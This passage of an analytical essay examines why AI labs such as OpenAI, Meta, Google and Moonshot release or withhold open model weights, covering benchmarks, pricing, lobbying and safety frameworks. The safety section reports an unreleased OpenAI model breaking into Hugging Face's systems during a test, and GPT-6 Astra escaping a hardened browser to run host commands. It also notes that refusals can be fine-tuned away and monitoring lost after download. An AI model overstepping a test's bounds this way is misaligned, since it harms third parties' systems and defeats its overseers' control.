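Other measurements mostly agree. In August 2025, Artificial Analysis gave gpt-oss-120b a score of 58 on its index, against 59 for DeepSeek's R1-0528 and 64 for Alibaba's Qwen3 235B. A day later, in *GPT-5 Benchmarks and Analysis* (2025), it gave GPT-5 a 68. But by November, after it had revised the index and added two tests of tool use, gpt-oss-120b scored 61 and Qwen3 235B scored 57. Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K2-Thinking* (2025) said gpt-oss had briefly regained the open-weight lead for the United States. So whether OpenAI caught up with the Chinese labs or fell just short depends on which tests one counts.

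OpenAI's gpt-oss clearly led in efficiency. According to Artificial Analysis, it was the strongest model that fit on a single H100 chip, while R1's file was more than ten times as large. It also reasoned more briefly, using 21 million tokens to complete the firm's index, compared with 99 million for R1-0528. It was the best American open-weight model by a clear margin.

gpt-oss was better at some tasks than others. *The Re-Opening of OpenAI* compared OpenAI's results with those of R1-0528: gpt-oss-120b scored higher in a simulated customer-service job (67.8% to 63.9%) and slightly lower on advanced science questions (80.1% to 81.3%). Different organisations ran some of these tests, so small differences mean little. In *OpenAI's GPT-OSS Is Already Old News*, Mowshowitz judged the models good at the kinds of reasoning they were built for, but noted that they knew little about the world. He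 also noted that many users reported trouble with other tasks, including using tools, although some of them may have set the models up wrongly.

OpenAI declined to publish benchmarks comparing gpt-oss with DeepSeek or Qwen. It said in its press briefing that others could run the tests and "make up their own minds", Goldman reported. OpenAI did compare gpt-oss with Chinese models in its biology testing, and the strength of those rivals was a reason to go ahead with the release.

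### What a leader loses by opening a model

When a lab releases a model openly, how much it gives up depends more on the model's lead over the best free model than on the lab's rank.

Suppose a job is worth $10 to a customer when the best free model does it, $10.50 when a leading lab's mid-range model does it, and $16 when the lab's flagship does it. Each model costs $2 to run. Anyone can host the free model, so competition keeps its price near $2, which leaves the customer $8 ahead. To win that customer, the lab can charge at most $2.50 for the mid-range model, a margin of 50 cents, or $8 for the flagship, a margin of $6.

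If the lab now publishes the mid-range weights, it loses 50 cents on each mid-range job and must also cut the flagship's price by 50 cents, because the customer's free option has improved by that much. If it publishes the flagship, it loses the full $6. A trailing lab whose best model is worth only $9.50 has no margin to lose. If its best model is worth $11, the lab gives up a dollar on each of its few sales by publishing it, and lowers the leader's price by a dollar on every sale.

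So a leader loses little by opening a model that rivals already match, and gpt-oss seems to be one. OpenAI also had better models to sell two days later. The smallest of the paid models it launched then, GPT-5 nano, scores 140.9 on Epoch AI's index, about the same as gpt-oss-120b. And if Ball is right that margins shrink within months, OpenAI could have earned little more from a model at the level of o1, which it had released the previous December.

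With gpt-oss, OpenAI gave customers who will not use a Chinese model a much better free option than they had before, and it presumably lost some paid business as a result. Ball listed five federal departments, NASA and Congress as having blocked their staff from using Chinese AI, though a senior Pentagon official disputed how far the restrictions went. For these customers, the best free alternative in August 2025 was something like Llama 4 Maverick, and gpt-oss scored seven and a half points higher.

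Prices suggest the same. Artificial Analysis found that cloud companies charged a median of $0.69 per million output tokens for gpt-oss-120b. OpenAI charged $4.40 for o4-mini, which also needed about four times as many tokens to complete the index. The output gpt-oss needed to complete it therefore cost about one twenty-fifth as much, which gave anyone using o4-mini a strong financial reason to switch for work that gpt-oss could handle.

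Lambert suggested at the time that OpenAI may have released gpt-oss as a "scorched earth" move, Turing Post reports. In this reading, OpenAI deliberately wrecked the cheap end of the market for everyone, including its own o4-mini, just before launching GPT-5 for customers who pay more. A leader with a strong premium product could well profit from that. But the two-day gap between the releases is weaker evidence for this reading than it looks, because OpenAI had planned to publish gpt-oss in June and postponed it twice.

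### OpenAI's stated reasons

OpenAI gave several reasons for releasing gpt-oss but did not say that it was catching up. Most of the reasons are in *Open weights and AI for all* (2025), which it published the same day.

One reason for releasing gpt-oss was that some customers need to run models on their own machines. Some governments and institutions may not send data out of the country or to an outside cloud service, so OpenAI could not sell them access to a model on its own servers. The design of gpt-oss is good evidence for this motive, because OpenAI went to considerable trouble to fit the larger model onto one chip and the smaller one onto a home computer, which would have made little sense if the release were only a gesture. Greg Brockman, by then OpenAI's president, told reporters that the company saw open models as "complementary to the other products that we release" (quoted in Goldman).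 But such customers had existed for years, and OpenAI had left them to Meta and then to the Chinese labs, so their needs explain the design of gpt-oss better than they explain its release in 2025.

OpenAI gave far more space to the need for an American alternative. It wrote of putting other countries' AI on "US-led rails", of giving "swing states" a reason to choose democratic over autocratic AI, and of models as a form of soft power. It said the release was meant to align with US policy, and cited the White House's new AI Action Plan, which favoured open weights. Much of this is lobbying language, but the dates support the explanation. R1 appeared in January 2025. In March, OpenAI told the White House that the country needed both open and closed models, and announced that it would release an open one. This explanation is hard to separate from the catch-up thesis, though, since an American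 alternative was urgent only because the Chinese open models were better than the American ones.

OpenAI also appealed to its mission of spreading the benefits of AI widely. Altman said that he wanted "to get AI into the hands of the most people possible". This mission cannot explain the change by itself, because OpenAI had the same mission in 2020 and 2023, when it kept GPT-3 and GPT-4 closed. Reputation is a more plausible reason. Altman had already conceded that the company was on the wrong side of history, and Turing Post said that OpenAI was not well liked among developers and benefited from launching the models with Hugging Face, which developers did like. The 2016 email about openness and recruitment shows that OpenAI's founders had long understood that it was useful to appear generous.

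Supporting research is the motive with the least evidence, and it looks more like a welcome result of the decision than a reason for it. Altman hoped the release would "enable new kinds of research", and the United Nations University (UNU) considered the visible chain of thought a real contribution to safety work. But R1 already let users read its reasoning, and OpenAI would probably have released the base models if it had put researchers first.

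### A real exception?

The strongest evidence that gpt-oss was an exception is that OpenAI gave away a model close to one it was selling, when it had little need to. Gordon's article puts the company's value at $300 billion, and OpenAI had a flagship ready that would top the independent rankings within two days, so it did not need a free model to prove that it was advanced. It could have left the open market to Meta and the Chinese labs, as it had for years. Instead it published, under a licence that lets anyone sell the result, a model that its announcement put at "near-parity with OpenAI o4-mini on core reasoning benchmarks", a line that Willison (2025) singled out with some surprise in *OpenAI’s new open weight (Apache 2) models are really good*. At the time, o4-mini was a current paid product, less than four months old. On this view the strict version is false, and anyone defending the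 motive version has to explain why a company at the top of the field would undercut itself.

The best reply is that OpenAI released little it could still charge much for. gpt-oss nearly matched o4-mini on reasoning tests, but o4-mini is six points ahead on Epoch AI's broader index. The architecture used only publicly known components. Aleksa Gordic, a former Google DeepMind researcher, told Goldman that this is how a company shares something useful while removing "any risk to their core business". Most importantly, OpenAI had not published a language model's weights for almost six years, and it was a late entrant to the open-weight market, behind three Chinese labs. Gordon concluded that American AI was, for once, "following, not leading".

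OpenAI's lead among closed models was also weaker when it decided to release an open model than when it released it. Epoch AI found that GPT-4 led its index for about a year and that no model has led for as long since. The second-longest lead was o1's, at little more than three months. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro overtook o1 in late March 2025, less than a week before Altman announced the open model. OpenAI had already shown results from o3, which it released in April, so it probably didn't think it had been beaten. But its lead was less secure than in 2023, and it committed to open weights during one of the few weeks when a competitor's public model scored higher than its own.

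That favours the motive version, but the claim has to be narrower to be worth testing. Almost every lab is behind in some market at any given time, so if being behind in any market counts, no release could contradict the thesis. The narrower claim is that OpenAI opened weights in 2025 because it was behind in open weights. In November 2025 Moonshot AI released Kimi K2 Thinking, which scored 67 on Artificial Analysis' revised index, against 61 for gpt-oss-120b. OpenAI was then clearly behind in open weights again, so on the narrower claim it had the same reason as before to release another model.

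## Do labs' later choices fit the catch-up thesis?

OpenAI has published at least two more sets of open weights since gpt-oss. Both are specialised tools, and neither is a frontier model.

### A content moderator and a privacy filter

The gpt-oss-safeguard models, which OpenAI released on 29 October 2025, classify text according to a policy that a developer writes. A gaming forum could give the model its policy on cheating and a user's post, and get back a verdict and the reasoning behind it. Most moderation classifiers learn a policy indirectly from thousands of labelled examples, so changing the policy means retraining them. With gpt-oss-safeguard, the developer only has to edit the policy. According to OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), the company fine-tuned the two models from gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, using a method it had developed for its own moderation.

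In one of OpenAI's tests, a model had to judge each text correctly under several policies at once, and both safeguard models beat the reasoning version of GPT-5. OpenAI had therefore released open models that outperformed its flagship, though only at this task. It also conceded that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still do better, and that the reasoning takes too much computation to run on everything people post to a large platform.

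Privacy Filter followed on 22 April 2026, the date on its model card (OpenAI, 2026). It finds and masks names, addresses, account numbers, passwords and other personal information in text. OpenAI started from a language model but replaced the part that predicts the next word with one that labels every token in a single pass, so Privacy Filter cannot write text. It has 1.5 billion parameters, as many as the full GPT-2, but uses only 50 million of them for each token. On a standard test it caught 98% of the personal details, and 94% of what it flagged was personal.

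Like CLIP and Whisper, these releases count against the strict version of the thesis, that leading labs never release weights. They are consistent with the flagship version, since neither model is a substitute for GPT-5. They fit the motive version poorly. OpenAI said Privacy Filter improved on what was already on the market, so the company was not catching up in that area.

### Has gpt-oss had a successor?

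OpenAI's own pages show no new general-purpose open-weight model up to early November 2026. In April, its Hugging Face page still presented the two gpt-oss models as its "new open-weight language models". OpenAI listed nine releases from 9 July to 4 November, including GPT-6 Astra and several cheaper models, and described none of them as open-weight. The evidence for May and June is thinner, but a news report on 22 July still referred to OpenAI's "own open source model" in the singular. In late August, OpenAI's *Jalapeño’s first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* used gpt-oss-120b to demonstrate the speed of the company's new chip. A release since early November is possible, but there is no sign of one.

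OpenAI's later conduct doesn't fit well with the narrower claim that it opened weights in 2025 because it was behind in open weights. Kimi K2 Thinking had passed gpt-oss by November 2025, but OpenAI didn't respond with another open model over the next year, so being behind was evidently not enough to prompt a second release. A defender of the claim could reply that the Chinese models had become so good that OpenAI could have matched them only by giving away something close to its best. That may well be true, but it explains OpenAI's conduct by what it would have to give up, which is the flagship version of the thesis.

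### What OpenAI told Washington

In July 2026 Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, and the Trump administration reportedly considered banning Chinese open models. OpenAI's position over the next two weeks is unclear.

*OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (Axios, 22 July 2026) reported that both companies were warning policymakers about powerful open-weight models. OpenAI had also warned against distillation, which is training one model on another's outputs. But its spokesperson told Axios that Chinese advances "are not an argument against openness" and called for a national framework for evaluating new models. The company did not explain how open weights would fit into the framework.

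Two days later, Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and 22 others published a letter urging the government not to crack down on open weights (Microsoft, 2026, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*). OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were missing (The Next Web, *The AI giants just broke with OpenAI and Anthropic on open weights*). According to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026), OpenAI and Google signed over the weekend, but Anthropic did not. Willison (2026, *Open letters about AI development*) counted 235 signatories by early August.

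The New York Times reported, citing unnamed sources, that OpenAI and Anthropic were quietly lobbying regulators to restrict open models, even as Altman said publicly that he supported them. The newspaper's summary appears in Techmeme's *OpenAI and Anthropic quietly lobby Washington regulators to restrict open-source AI models*. According to a reader's digest of the article, relayed in the Latent Space newsletter's *Much ado about Open Weights* (2026), the two companies were most concerned about Chinese models nearing the level of the best American ones, and officials leaned towards action against particular firms.

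OpenAI gave its statement to Axios before the Times report came out, so the statement does not answer the report's allegation. Brockman's denial does not answer it either. AskFuzz reported that he told reporters on 23 July that OpenAI had taken no part in discussions with the administration about banning Chinese open-weight models. Even if true, that denial is narrower than the allegation, because a company can press for mandatory tests or for penalties on distillation, either of which would restrict open models, without discussing a ban.

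OpenAI could also sign the letter and lobby for action against Moonshot without much contradiction. In the text Microsoft published, the signatories defend distillation as a normal technique but accept that "unlawful efforts to extract value from closed models" are a legitimate concern. Forlini (2026), in *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available*, doubted that any of the signatories were disinterested. She suggested that OpenAI feared a government that decides which models companies may offer, because the company had to work closely with officials before it released GPT-5.6 Sol in June.

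If the Times was right, the lobbying is good evidence for the commercial argument behind the thesis, since a leading lab can charge more when free models are harder to use. It is weaker evidence about when a lab will open its own weights.

Altman addressed that question more directly on the podcast *Invest Like the Best*. In the Chinese translation in Huxiu's *Sam Altman谈Kimi、蒸馏和机器人* (2026), he says that OpenAI aims to offer the best combination of intelligence and price at every point on the curve, and that this includes open source. He adds that many people will want to own and modify their weights. He also expects intelligence to become a commodity, and thinks OpenAI's lasting advantages are its computing capacity and its users' habits. On that view, OpenAI would lose fairly little by releasing open weights. Yet its newest general-purpose open model was then almost a year old, and K3 was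 far ahead of it.

An older email from Altman suggests a motive that the catch-up thesis leaves out. On 1 October 2022 he told OpenAI's board that he wanted to release a model about as capable as GPT-3 that would run on consumer hardware, before the start-up Stability AI or someone else did. Willison (2026) quotes the email, which became public in Musk's lawsuit. Altman thought the release would discourage others from publishing similarly powerful models and make it "harder for new efforts to get funded". OpenAI was well ahead at the time, and GPT-3 was more than two years old. Altman thus thought open weights could help keep followers behind, which counts against the motive version of the thesis. The email fits the flagship version well, because the model he proposed to release was far from OpenAI's best. OpenAI did not release such a model until gpt-oss, and the email makes Lambert's "scorched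 earth" reading of that release more plausible.

### Safety predicts closed flagships too

Safety is a serious rival explanation to the catch-up thesis. The most capable models are also the most dangerous, so a lab that cared only about safety would close its best models and open its weaker ones. The flagship version of the thesis predicts the same pattern, so an outsider couldn't tell the two explanations apart by this alone.

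GPT-6 Astra is the clearest case so far. On 1 September 2026, two days before releasing Astra, OpenAI announced that the model had met the Critical threshold for cybersecurity, the higher of the two levels in its Preparedness Framework. No earlier OpenAI model had reached that level in any category. A model meets the threshold if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended systems without human help, or can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets from a general instruction. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes testing the model on 20 recently disclosed flaws in V8, the program that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. During the test, Astra also found and used two unreported flaws. In another test, it broke out of a hardened browser and ran commands on the host computer.

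OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) groups safeguards against malicious users under three claims: users cannot get dangerous help from the model, monitoring would stop them in time, or only trustworthy people have access. OpenAI wrote its examples for the High level, which is below Critical, so a Critical model should need at least as much protection. The table lists Astra's main safeguards and what would happen to each if OpenAI published the weights.

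| Safeguard | On OpenAI's servers | After a download |
|---|---|---|
| Trained refusals | Astra refused 91.5% of requests in tests that tried to trick it into helping with cyberattacks | Still in the weights, but fine-tuning can remove them |
| Training to respect limits | Astra stays within its authorised task more reliably than GPT-5.6 Sol | Still in the weights, but fine-tuning can undo it |
| Classifiers | Separate programs screen for misuse | The user can leave them out |
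| Account limits | Astra refuses more to accounts that OpenAI considers risky | There are no accounts |
| Live monitoring | OpenAI checks the model's reasoning and actions and can stop a task | OpenAI sees nothing |
| Restricted access | Only approved users get the most advanced cyber abilities | Everyone has the whole model |

Only the first two would survive, and OpenAI's researchers had already shown in the worst-case study of gpt-oss that they could train refusals away. Filtering the training data, as OpenAI did for gpt-oss, holds up better, because an attacker then has to teach the model what it never learned. Filtering would probably help much less with Astra, whose ability to find new flaws rests on the same understanding of software that makes it a good programmer. Publishing the weights would also defeat the purpose of encrypting OpenAI's internal copies of the model, a protection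 described in its *Safety overview* (2026). OpenAI could in principle give the weights to a few vetted partners, since it lists releasing weights among the conditions it might vary by user.

OpenAI's stated policy would therefore rule out an open Astra even if the model earned nothing, so Astra's closure tells us little about commercial motives. Earlier models help more in separating the two explanations. In April 2025 OpenAI wrote in the framework that, in its evaluations so far, even its most advanced models without any safeguards were not capable enough to pose severe risks in areas such as biology and cybersecurity. By its own account, then, it had not needed to keep GPT-4 or o1 closed to prevent mass harm. Lesser harms could still have mattered, including misuse by state-backed hackers like those whose accounts it had cut off. But Sutskever had ranked competition above safety when GPT-4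 came out, and the framework gives no reason to doubt him.

OpenAI's rules also make the two explanations hard to separate. If another developer releases a model with High or Critical capabilities and weaker safeguards, OpenAI may relax its requirements, provided that it says so publicly, does not meaningfully increase the overall risk and stays more protective than the other developer. OpenAI made a similar comparison before it released gpt-oss. By this standard, a model adds less risk the further it is behind the models anyone can already download. Even a lab with no commercial motive would therefore release its weights when it was behind and withhold them when it was ahead.

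Safety can also be an argument for open models. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, argued that defenders need them too. In July an unreleased OpenAI model had broken into Hugging Face's systems during a cybersecurity test, and Huang said that an open-weight model helped contain the intrusion while a closed one blocked essential forensic work, Latent Space reports. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, thought broad access was at least as likely to favor attackers as defenders. Each man's view suits his company's business, so it is hard for outsiders to judge whether he is sincere.

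### Meta, Google and Moonshot

**Meta** fits the motive version worst. It published the Llama models for years while trailing the leading closed labs, as the thesis predicts. But it switched to closed models with Muse Spark in April 2026, when it does not seem to have been in the lead either. Its last open flagship from 2025, Llama 4 Maverick, had scored 17 points below GPT-5 on Epoch AI's index. Meta may have closed its models because it hoped to lead soon, but the thesis becomes very hard to refute if it counts a lab's hopes as well as its results. In August Meta returned to open weights with Muse Glimmer, a few weeks after it had signed the open-weights letter and its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had argued for spreading powerful AI widely, according to Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026). If Meta was behind throughout, its rank cannot explain why it closed its models in April and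 returned to open weights in August. It is unclear whether Meta has kept its promise on Muse Spark 1.2, which would better test how much it is willing to give away.

Google has been steadier. It sells the closed Gemini models and publishes weights for a separate family, Gemma. In July 2026, more than a year after Gemini 2.5 Pro took the lead, TechRadar's *OpenAI quietly signs letter from Nvidia, Microsoft, and Meta* (2026) still described Google as a company that regularly releases open models. Google kept publishing weights after taking the lead, which contradicts the strict version and does little to support the motive version. The flagship version fits Google almost perfectly, but so does the safety explanation.

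Moonshot comes closest to challenging the flagship version. It launched Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and published the weights about ten days later. The model has 2.8 trillion parameters and uses 104 billion of them for each token. Latent Space called it the best open-weight model in the world and said it had beaten Anthropic's closed Claude Opus 4.8 on several independent tests. K3 scored 58.2% on FrontierCode, a test from the AI coding agent company Cognition, which considered it the first open model to approach frontier performance there. K3 also reached first place among all models in a public ranking for building web pages, which Anthropic's newer Opus 5 topped at around the same time.

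These results are the latest measure of the gap between open and closed models, and no single number summarizes them. In August 2025 the best open model trailed GPT-5 by five points on Epoch AI's index. The investor Tunguz charted both groups' Chatbot Arena scores and found them nearly level for most of a year after R1, until GPT-5.2 and Anthropic's Fable 5 put closed models ahead again. K3 then narrowed the gap. In late July it roughly matched the best closed models at some coding tasks, while Opus 5 led the general text ranking. Astra came out five weeks later and was much stronger than GPT-5.6 Sol at cybersecurity, so the gap has probably widened since, at least in that field.

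Moonshot was therefore slightly behind when it gave away its best model, which all three versions of the thesis allow. Its licence suggests that it thought the model had value, contrary to what Ball's argument about second-rate Chinese models would imply. Hosting companies with revenue above $20 million a year need a separate agreement with Moonshot, and products with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue must display the name "Kimi K3". The hosting clause matters more because the model is too large for most customers to run themselves, so they will have to rent it from a hosting company. One engineer planning to run K3 estimated that the weights take up about 1.4 terabytes, too much for a server with eight of Nvidia's H200 chips. The licence lets Moonshot publish its weights and still limit the competition among hosts that keeps free models cheap. A lab that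 did take the lead would therefore have less to lose by opening its best model than the catch-up thesis assumes.
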